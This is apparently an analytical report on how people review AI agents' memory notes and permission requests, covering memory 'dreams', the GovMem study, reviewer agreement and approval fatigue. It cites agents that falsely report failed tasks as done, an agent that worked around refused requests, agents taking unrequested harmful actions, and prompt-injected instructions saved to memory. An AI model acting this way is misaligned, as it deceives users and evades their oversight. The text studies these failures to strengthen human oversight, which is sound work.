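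To check such things, the reviewer needs to know where an entry came from. The version history described in Anthropic's *Memory Versions* records the session, user or credential behind each change to a file, but it doesn't link a sentence to the transcript passage that supports it. A dream runs as its own session, so the history of a new lesson presumably leads to the dream rather than to the sessions in which agents learned it.

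The reviewer can open the transcript of the dream, which Anthropic keeps, and look up what Claude read before it wrote the lesson. This is reasonable for one surprising entry but very slow for dozens of entries drawn from up to 100 sessions. Anthropic lets developers set conventions for the whole store in their instructions, so a developer could make the review easier by asking for a source beside every entry. Someone would still have to check that the sources support the entries.

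Without sources, reviewers may rely on remarks like the one in the demonstration, in which Claude vouches for a memory. Such a remark does not replace the evidence, and it stays in the store, where later agents and the model in the next dream will read it as a reason to trust the entry.

The documentation doesn't describe a way to accept or reject the changes in a dream one by one, but the developer can edit the new store by hand before attaching it. Rejecting a single replacement means copying the old text back from the old store, and rejecting a merge means restoring all the entries that went into it. Anthropic warns that telling Claude to change a particular sentence generally has no effect.

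Dreams also have no built-in record of the decision to accept a result. The record of a dream lists its inputs, instructions, model, result and cost, but has no field for who reviewed the result or why they accepted it. The developer just attaches the store to a session. A company that wants to know later who approved a false entry has to keep its own log.

### An illustration with 300 entries

Suppose a rebuilt store has 300 entries, of which 120 differ from the old store. All the figures in this example are invented. Seventy of the 120 are merged duplicates, 35 have a new value and 15 are new lessons. If a merge takes one minute to check, a replaced value four minutes and a new lesson ten, the review takes

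70 × 1 + 35 × 4 + 15 × 10 = 360 minutes,

or six hours. That doesn't include entries that Claude deleted outright, which the reviewer has to look for in the old store. It also leaves out the 180 unchanged entries, some of which may be wrong.

Few developers will want to spend a day on this, so a spot check is tempting. Say six of the 120 changes are bad, and the reviewer checks 20 of them at random and recognises every bad one they see. On average they will find one of the six. The chance that they find none is

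(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) / (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115),

which is about 33%. In a third of cases, then, a careful spot check would make the store look flawless.

If the reviewer finds a bad entry, it isn't obvious what to do. They could discard the store, but this would also discard 114 good changes. They could fix the one entry and attach the rest, which leaves about five bad ones in place. Or they could take the discovery as a sign that they should read everything. Someone who reviews entries one at a time can be strict, because rejecting a bad one wastes only the time spent reading it.

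It is nearly impossible to be strict when reviewing a whole store at once. If each of the 120 changes had just a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that all were good would be 0.99^120, or about 30%, so a reviewer who rejected every dream containing a bad change would discard about seven in ten.

The more sensible test is whether the new store is better than the old one, which also had mistakes. If Claude corrected 25 stale entries and introduced six errors, agents using the new store have 19 fewer wrong entries. But the count can mislead, because one false note about which database is safe to delete could do more harm than 25 stale notes about formatting.

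This test makes it easy to accept everything. The new store will usually look tidier than the old one, the company has already paid for the dream, and rejecting the new store means keeping one that everyone knows is a mess. Reviewers' attention also tends to fade over a long run of approvals.

The longer the review takes, the more notes the developer also has to carry over by hand. Agents keep writing to the old store while the dream runs and while the developer reads the result, and the new store will lack those notes because Claude copied the old one at the start. Attaching both stores would preserve the recent notes, but it would also bring back the duplicates and contradictions that the dream was meant to remove.

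Smaller dreams would help with most of these problems. Anthropic recommends starting with a small batch of sessions until the developer is satisfied with the quality, and using several focused stores rather than one large one. If a dream changes 12 entries in the same proportions, the review takes 36 minutes, and one bad merge no longer puts more than a hundred good changes at risk. The reviewer may not read any less over a year, but each decision covers few enough changes for a person to read.

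### Read-only stores

Developers using Anthropic's memory system can instead prevent agents from changing the trusted text at all. A developer can make a store read-only when attaching it to a session. The file system then rejects the agent's attempts to write to it, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. A session can have up to eight stores, each with its own permission setting.

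The agents in Murag's demonstration have two kinds of store. An organisation-wide store holds runbooks (step-by-step guides for common problems), service targets and the names of the people to contact. It rarely changes, and the agents can only read it. They record what they learn from alerts in a team store, which they can read and edit.

The technology site i-SCOOP gives a security reason for this separation. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into saving an instruction, the agent can't save it to a store it has no permission to change.

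Read-only stores save reviewers a lot of work because agents can't produce candidates for them directly, so people only review what they decide to add. However, Anthropic gives agents read and write access by default, so a developer who doesn't think about permissions gets no protection. A runbook in a read-only store can also go stale, and nobody can correct it during a session. Agents also still read the writable store next to it, where a false note can mislead them.

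The setting also applies to a store's attachment to a session, not to the store itself. A dream with update_existing needs only a credential that can write to memory stores, so someone with that credential could apparently rewrite a store that every agent can only read.

The same setting matters after a dream. If the developer reviews a rebuilt store and then attaches it with the default permissions, the next agent can change any entry within minutes, and the approval then covers a version that no longer exists. To avoid this, the developer could attach the approved store as read-only and give agents a second, writable store for working notes. The next dream would take the approved store and recent transcripts as inputs and write its result to a new store, which agents wouldn't see until someone reviewed it. Agents could still act on unreviewed working notes, but those notes would reach the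 approved store only through a dream and a person's review.

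## An experiment on which agent notes are safe to keep

A company whose agents write more than its staff can read has to decide which notes a person should see. Qi, Xu and Li tested one way to do this in *When Not to Write Memory*, a preprint from July 2026. Their program, GovMem, promotes some notes without human approval, rejects others and sends the rest to a person. The researchers compared its choices with human labels. Two people judged every note in the hardest set and often disagreed, so the paper also provides evidence about how consistent human reviewers are.

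### Five notes from one source

Agreement between agents' notes can look like stronger evidence than it is. For example, five agents might each save a note that a project's tests only run with a certain option switched on. Perhaps one agent worked this out in March, and the other four read its note, used the option and wrote down the same thing. The four later notes then add no evidence to the first, and if a programmer made the option unnecessary in April, all five are out of date.

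The paper's central point is that repetition like this is not independent evidence. The problem can arise even if agents never read each other's notes. They may have received the same prompt or relied on the same faulty tool, or one agent may have repeated itself.

Agreement among agents is strong evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) starts from the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Five independent agents who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

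Agents working separately can still make the same mistakes because their models learned from similar data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information is lost this way. They used language models as judges, which had to choose the better of two responses, and recorded each judge's errors. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

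n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With no correlation, this is just n. With ρ = 1, as when every agent copies the same note, it is 1 however many agents there are. The researchers built the ten judges in their main group from five models, giving each model two different prompts. These judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate but shared more of their errors. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been, and the three were worth about 1.4. The formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, only how much independent information the votes contain.

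Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had almost the same correlation (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding smaller open models brought in more independent evidence.

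Repeated success can also make agents less careful. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents do a task with a calendar, task list or mail program, then changed one detail of how the program worked without telling them. When the documentation left out what the agents needed to know, they succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience. In a test with complete documentation, success after the change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. A reviewer could easily see notes about ten successful tasks as strong support, although they all describe how the program worked before the change.

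Summaries can hide a shared source, and so can notes merged in a dream. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A reviewer could then see that five notes lead back to one.

### How GovMem decides

GovMem handles each candidate note in four steps. It first estimates how much independent support the note has, so the five notes about the test option should count for little more than one. It then looks for counterevidence, such as a later report that the tests run without the option. Next it assigns a scope, for example one version of one repository. Finally, it promotes the note, rejects it or marks it as needing review.

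The program is deliberately cautious and sends any note with unclear support to a person, even if it finds no evidence against the note. The search for counterevidence is probably the weakest step, since Qi, Xu and Li describe it as lightweight and based on reports. It could easily miss a change that nobody reported.

In a simulation, GovMem cut the false promotion rate from 59.7% to 4.0% while still promoting 96% of the good notes. But the researchers built the simulated notes around the same signals that GovMem looks for, so the result mostly shows that the program works as designed.

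### The test on 120 notes

The next test used 120 human-labelled candidates from 79 project reports and records of agents' work. It compared GovMem with GPT-5.5 as a machine reviewer and with a rule that checks a note's sources and scope but not whether the sources depend on each other. GPT-5.5 could pass doubtful notes to people, unlike the machine reviewers in some products, which decide by themselves whether to admit a note.

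| Method | Promoted | Wrongly promoted | Sent to people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 | 3 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 | 6 |

Switching from the source-and-scope rule to GPT-5.5 gives people 40 more notes to review and leaves 32 fewer bad ones in the store, or about 1.25 extra reviews per error avoided. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GovMem adds another 38 reviews and avoids six more errors, or about six reviews per error. The extra reviewing could be worthwhile for notes about a hospital's systems but not for notes about code formatting.

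GovMem also held back many good notes. Its recall here was 44.8%, which implies that 67 of the 120 notes deserved promotion and GovMem promoted 30 of them, while GPT-5.5 promoted 65. The other 53 notes counted as bad because the people labelling them wanted to reject them or see more evidence.

If the few notes that each method rejected were all bad, GovMem therefore sent people 37 good notes and 46 bad ones, while GPT-5.5 sent them two good notes and 43 bad ones. People could have discarded everything GPT-5.5 sent them unread and lost only two good notes, although nobody could have known this in advance.

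The percentages in the table cover only the notes that each method promoted itself, but notes sent to people can end up in the store too. If the reviewers approve every good note and catch half of the bad ones, about 26% of the notes in GovMem's store would be bad, against 30% in GPT-5.5's. If they catch 90% of the bad ones, the figures are about 8% and 14%. GovMem's advantage thus depends on careful reviewers, and GovMem gives them nearly twice as much to read.

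A much simpler rule, which sends a person every note that lacks independent support, came close to GovMem's false promotion rate with less review. Qi, Xu and Li acknowledge that GovMem is not clearly better than rules of this kind. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking whether the support is independent, while the search for counterevidence and the check on scope added little on these notes.

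The paper's breakdown of 83 candidates by type of support is consistent with this. Under a rule that ignored dependence, 15% of the promoted notes with independent support were wrong, compared with 50% of those that relied on a shared tool and 71% of those in which one agent repeated itself. All the promoted notes from copied claims, shared prompts, untrustworthy sources and unknown origins were wrong. These groups are tiny (there were only three copied claims), but independent notes had a much lower error rate than every other group. GovMem still sent 25 of the 46 independent notes to people, which helps explain why the simpler rule needed less review.

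The numbers are too small to rank the methods with confidence. GovMem made one error in 31 promotions, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 14%. Qi, Xu and Li held out 35 of the 120 notes as a test set, where the false promotion rate was 11.1%, or one error in nine promotions. This must be the same error, since GovMem made only one in total.

GovMem's lead over GPT-5.5 could also be due to chance. If both were equally prone to error, GovMem would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, by a rough calculation that treats their promotions as separate samples.

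The notes also came from the researchers' own project. One reads "LLM extraction fidelity is a bottleneck". Another, which the reviewers rejected, reads "synthetic results are sufficient top-tier evidence". Both seem to be about the research behind the paper. Most companies' agents write about quite different subjects, such as customers, software and procedures.

### The harder test on public coding runs

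Qi, Xu and Li used public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, as evidence from outside the project. An early pilot seemed to favor GovMem. With one of the agents, half of the notes that simpler rules promoted were wrong, while GovMem promoted no wrong notes and sent 75% of candidates to people. But the pilot's labels were partly automatic.

They then filtered out text that looked like boilerplate and put together a harder set of 361 candidates. In a preliminary round, 11 were labelled as worth promoting, 300 as needing review and 50 as worth rejecting. People then judged 133 of the candidates: the 11 promising notes, 72 that an earlier version of GovMem had promoted although they had already looked suspicious in the preliminary analysis, and 50 borderline cases. Two reviewers looked at each note, and adjudication settled their disagreements.

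The final labels were 114 rejections, 19 deferrals and no safe automatic promotions. The reviewers rejected all 11 promising notes, even though these had passed a check for signs that someone had verified them. Of the 72 notes that GovMem had promoted, the reviewers rejected 55 and deferred 17.

Many of the rejected notes contained something that looked like proof. For example, pytest, a program for testing Python code, prints a report after each run. A note that includes this report looks well tested, even if the tests had nothing to do with the claim. Warnings and repeated commands had caused similar errors in the preliminary labelling.

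Other notes described what an agent had tried on a single task. Even if accurate, such a note gives the next agent no lesson that would safely apply to other tasks. Some candidates turned a list of files or a block of source code into general advice about procedure without showing that the advice was correct. Others recorded failed edits, guesses about the cause of a bug, or inspections that changed nothing as if they were lasting knowledge about the project.

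Other agent memories also contain false signs of success. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined web agents that save lessons from earlier tasks, with an automatic judge deciding which tasks succeeded. When the agent used Gemini on shopping tasks, 52.9% of the memories labelled as successes came from runs that had failed. With GPT, the figure was 59.5%. The agents nevertheless relied heavily on their memories. In 347 of 348 failed runs in Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents told the user that the job was done. An agent's report of success is therefore poor evidence for the lesson it draws from a task.

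None of the 133 notes met the paper's strict standard for automatic promotion, but this result can't show how often coding agents write useful notes. Even a true note can fail the standard, for instance because its scope is unclear. Qi, Xu and Li also chose these notes because they were likely to cause trouble, and the remaining 228 have only preliminary labels.

The experiment shows that a filter that made one error in 31 promotions on familiar notes can fail badly on notes from elsewhere. The boilerplate filter and the check for signs of verification didn't prevent that failure.

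### How far the reviewers agreed

Before adjudication, the two reviewers had given the same verdict on 58.6% of the notes, or 78 of the 133. Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who hand out verdicts at random will agree on some notes, and they will agree on many if both reject nearly everything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of notes on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one used each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

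The reviewers' kappa was 0.208, which implies that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. They agreed 11 percentage points more often than that, while perfect agreement would have been 52 points above chance. A common scale calls values up to 0.20 "slight" and values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", so 0.208 falls between the two. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary.

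Kappa is also hard to compare across studies. When one answer is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though raters nearly always agree (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Illinois Chicago, shows this effect. Two staff members independently accepted, edited or rejected 507 findings that an agent had written about researchers' careers. They agreed on whether to keep or reject a finding in 88% of cases. But because both kept most findings, they would have agreed 78% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.43.

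GovMem's reviewers, by contrast, agreed on only 59% of notes, so a lopsided set of verdicts can't explain their low kappa.

People can agree almost perfectly about some aspects of agents' work. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 195 of 200 records of agents using websites (kappa 0.95). It is harder to judge whether a note will be safe and useful to agents on other tasks, because that depends on tasks nobody has seen yet.

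Qi, Xu and Li reply that most of the disputes were over whether to reject a note or defer it. Either verdict keeps the note out of the store for now. This is a fair defence of their main result, because two reviewers can disagree about what to do with a note and still agree that no program should promote it automatically.

It is less reassuring for a company that wants to run such a system. A rejected note needs no further review, but a deferred one does and may still enter the store. If reviewers can't agree on which notes to drop, either deferred notes accumulate or someone drops useful ones.

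The kappa value also gives an idea of how much adjudication changed the labels. It implies that the two reviewers would have agreed by chance about 48% of the time. That figure would have been higher if both had rejected more than about 92 of the 133 notes, so at least one of them must have rejected about 92 or fewer. After adjudication, the count was 114. The final labels are therefore considerably harsher than at least one reviewer's first judgements, and a different adjudicator might have deferred many more notes.

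When an experiment treats one person's labels as the right answer and tests another person against them, the second person's catch rate depends partly on whether they share the first one's standards. A low score could mean that the second person missed bad notes, or that they would have deferred notes the first person rejected. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing reviewers on notes whose truth can be checked independently, such as a claim about a setting that anyone can look up.

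In Chicago, the outcome often depended on who was reviewing. Of the 93 findings that at least one of the two staff members rejected, both rejected only 31. Arvan and colleagues say the reviewers disagreed mainly about what counted as a completed impact and whether a grant belonged to the researcher in question. The reviewers shared a codebook, so written criteria don't remove such differences. It might help to ask separately whether a note is true, where it applies and whether another agent could use it, because reviewers could then see which of these they disagree about.

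### Harm and review time

Qi, Xu and Li prepared 35 test prompts: 12 with a false memory, 12 controls with the review step in place, and 11 with a safe memory. They had not run any of them when the paper appeared, so they had not measured whether bad notes cause harm.

Other studies fill part of this gap. Peng and colleagues, whose tests showed how much damage one wrong record can do, also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. A model identified 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it, and 40 remained after the researchers checked the sequence of events. They still call these cases candidates because nobody reran the sessions without the old information.

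*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) adds that some wrong records will get into memory even when people inspect the agent's work. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's starting memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though it saved no new records.

These results don't measure how much harm promoting the 133 notes from the coding agents would do. A guess about a bug, saved as a fact, could mislead a later agent for hours, while a pytest report may only take up space. Without a test of what agents do with such notes, nobody can tell how many failures the 114 rejections would prevent, or whether GovMem's extra reviews are worth the effort.

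The paper also doesn't report how long the reviewers took. GovMem's review burden was 69% in the test on 120 notes, but a note can take ten seconds or ten minutes to review.

Arvan and colleagues did record how long reviews took. Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher, and the median researcher had about 44 findings, so the reviewer had roughly 19 seconds to open the source for each finding, read it and choose a verdict. At that pace, GovMem's 83 notes would take less than half an hour. Four minutes per note is probably more realistic for debugging notes, because the reviewer may have to open the repository and run the code, and the 83 notes would then take five and a half hours.

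## What Claude Code's permission prompts show about attention

In 2026, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests that its coding agent, Claude Code, sent to paid testers for approval, and measured how often the testers caught them. It has also published figures on how ordinary users answer such requests. Both groups reviewed commands and file changes, which differ from notes in important ways. But like people who review notes, they had to decide on an agent's requests one after another, often while busy with something else.

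### Approving nearly everything

With manual approval, Claude Code can read files and run a few harmless commands, such as one that prints text, but it has to ask the user before it changes files or runs any other command. It waits for an answer each time, and a session can include dozens of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

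That article, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither article explains how the company counted, and users were adding rules that let some commands run without a prompt. The two figures may therefore cover different people and different commands, so the increase doesn't show that users became less careful.

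A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the agent rarely did anything wrong. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who stops every dangerous command and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of all requests. So does a user who lets every dangerous command through and refuses 3% of the harmless ones at random. If b is the share of bad requests, c the catch rate and r the share of good requests that the user refuses, the approval rate is

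1 − bc − (1 − b)r.

When b is 0.001, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so nobody can work out c from the approval rate.

Claude can also write a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This is better evidence that something is wrong with the prompts, because users of the same product don't approve everything by reflex. But they aren't necessarily better at spotting errors in plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and such disagreements are presumably much more common than dangerous commands.

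A plan also comes before the work and describes in ordinary language how Claude will do what the user asked for, so the user is well placed to judge whether it fits the request. A command comes up in the middle of the work and may involve something the user has never thought about, such as which folder needs deleting.

People who stop approving each step may still supervise the job as a whole. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt Claude more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder calls this difference small.

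In Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

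An organisation that requires approval for every note should expect its reviewers to look for similar shortcuts. Some software already offers one. For example, *memorywire* has an option to stop asking after a run of consistent decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

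### One dangerous command per session

For its August test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, so none of the projects were their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

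The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that the testers stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but part of it may come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The article doesn't explain how the organisers chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

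Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their daily work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared.

The participants had little reason to read every prompt carefully, since doing so would have slowed them down and a deleted folder in someone else's test environment would not have affected them. Engineers who could lose their own work might do better. But people may also take more care than usual when they know that someone is evaluating them, so the test could either underestimate or overestimate how well human reviewers perform.

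Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3%, as ordinary users do, then the testers who had already answered 50 prompts did barely better than someone refusing at random. By the formula for the false promotion rate, reviewers who caught 13.6% of bad notes and rejected 3% of good ones would reduce the share of bad notes from 10% before review to 9% in the store.

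Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this test to justify a change to it. Since 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which the classifier replaces the prompts. The company has an interest in users letting Claude work for longer, and poor results for human approval support its argument for the change. The article doesn't include the commands or the instructions that testers received, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

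Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps won't keep themselves safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through malicious text. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic had a model grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and users' own rules may have allowed some of the harmful commands without a click. Still, manual approval clearly doesn't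 stop every serious mistake, even when users have something to lose.

### What independent studies add

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests.

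These answers may be sincere and still wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the defects, so a company can't rely on asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention.

People do catch more when bad requests are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev) reports on 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game, who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed more of them towards the end of a run, but an average run had only about ten commands, so the cause could be either time pressure or fatigue. The game's creator, who wrote the report, doesn't present the game as an academic study.

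Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands with 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action and took about eight seconds for each. They refused about 6% of the actions the errands required.

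| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |

Someone who has just stopped two bad requests has reason to expect a third, whereas Anthropic's testers may have seen dozens of harmless prompts in a row. But the tests also differ in almost every other way. The players knew they were looking for threats. Yan's participants may have approved some extra actions because they liked them, and 30 of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport.

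Results from Yan's other two groups suggest that repetition and rarity aren't the whole problem, so showing people fewer requests may not solve it. In one group, a model let eight required actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to participants. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no more than the people who decided on all 18 actions.

In the other group, participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. The share of bad actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked about every action, although all three groups reported a strong sense of control. A session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire anyone, so fewer requests might still help over a full working day.

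### From commands to notes

Reviewing notes is difficult for many of the same reasons as the testers' task. Most candidate notes may be fine, many look alike, and stopping a bad one brings no visible reward. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more requests can make the outcome worse, because reviewers tire. Its evidence comes from modelling, with no human reviewers involved.

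Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the effect on notes. Suppose agents write 200 notes, ten of them bad, and a reviewer catches 17% of the bad ones among the first 50 notes and 5% after that. If the bad notes are spread evenly and the reviewer reads all 200, the reviewer catches 0.8 of them on average. If a filter instead selects 40 notes for review, including eight of the bad ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4, and the other two bad notes skip review. Either way, more than eight of the ten bad notes enter the store, so a filter can't make up for such a low catch rate.

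Approving notes can interrupt people less than approving Claude Code's actions. Claude Code stops at a permission prompt until the user answers, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. An agent can usually finish its task while a note waits for approval, so a reviewer can set aside an hour for notes instead of dealing with each one as it arrives.

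But batching also puts many decisions in a row, and attention seems to fade over a long series of decisions. Fifty permission prompts may take only a few minutes, while 50 notes at four minutes each take more than three hours. Attention might last longer when each decision needs some thought, or it might run out after far fewer notes. Nobody seems to have measured this, so short batches are the safer choice.

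Someone other than the agent's user can also review the notes. A programmer who refuses a command delays their own work, which gives them a reason to approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that overseers not benefit from approval, and that people rotate between tasks to prevent fatigue. But as with Cognition's shared skills, an outside reviewer wasn't there when the agent learned the lesson.

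Organisations could try to make reviewing notes more like reviewing plans, with fewer and larger decisions. For instance, a reviewer could decide at the start of a project what kinds of lessons agents may save, or read one summary of everything that a week's notes would change. The summary would have the same problem as Anthropic's dreams, because when one decision covers a hundred changes, it is hard to reject them all over a single bad one.

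A low catch rate may be less dangerous for notes than for commands. A command that wipes a database does its damage at once, while a false note does nothing until an agent reads it, and someone can still withdraw it. But a false note can mislead every agent that reads it until someone notices the error, whereas a command runs only once.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent in either case. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. An agent could similarly resubmit a rejected claim in different words, which is another reason to keep rejected notes on record.

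False notes are probably also harder to recognise than the planted commands were. If the commands really were clearly dangerous, a tester who knew some programming could recognise them just by reading them. A reviewer of notes has to open the source, and may still miss the error because they don't understand enough. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed defects that passed the checks. A false note can enter the store without failing any check unless someone has built one to catch it.

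The reviewer also sees only what the agent chose to write. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Someone reviewing a note about a workaround may similarly check that the workaround works without asking whether there was a better solution.

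Anthropic's method of testing reviewers would work well for notes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in agents' output to see whether people catch them. If a company planted 50 false notes and its reviewers caught half, it would know their catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. If one note in every 100 were planted, the reviewers would have to read 5,000 notes, which would take about 28 days for two people who together read 180 a day. Planting false notes more often would shorten the test, but reviewers who keep finding them will start to look for them and do better than usual.

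The planted notes should contain the kinds of mistakes that agents make, such as recording a plan as something already under way. The software has to keep these notes out of the store even when a reviewer approves them.

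## Reviewing agent-written documents as pull requests

Software teams can review agents' notes without building a separate approval system if they keep the notes in the same repository as the code. An agent opens a pull request to add or change a note, and merging it accepts the change. The reviewer sees the new text next to the old, and the team can later look up who made the change and undo it. But reviewers then have to split their time between notes and code, and agents are producing far more code than people used to.

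### One line in AGENTS.md

The best-known file of this kind is AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that many coding agents load at the start of every session. Claude Code uses a similar file named CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file. The files usually explain how the repository is laid out and how to build and test the code. Longer documents often go in a docs folder, and agents open them when needed.

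Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in how a program displays dates. It can't get the full test suite to pass because the test database isn't running on its machine. The quick tests, which skip the database, pass. The agent fixes the bug and opens a pull request that changes four code files and adds one line to AGENTS.md: "Use the quick tests. The full suite is broken."

The reviewer sees a correct fix and a tip that looks helpful. They would have to run the full suite on a machine with the database to find out that the tip is false, and they have no reason to do that for a change to date formats.

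After the merge, every new session loads that line. Agents stop running the database tests, so a later change that breaks the database passes every test that anyone runs. The team will probably look for the cause in that later change, not in AGENTS.md. A mistake in the date code would only have affected dates, and tests might have caught it, but no test checks a sentence in an instruction file. In a docs page about testing, the same sentence would have misled only the agents that opened the page.

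Agents do follow these files. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap may be because the projects that mention uv are the ones that need it. But agents also ran more tests and read more files when they had an instruction file.

A team could require changes to AGENTS.md to come in a separate pull request, approved by someone who maintains the part of the project the changes describe. In the example, that person would probably know that the full suite works, or would at least ask to see the error message. But pull requests only cover the repository, and some tools keep notes elsewhere. GitHub Copilot, for example, has a separate memory where no person approves each entry.

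### Twice as many pull requests

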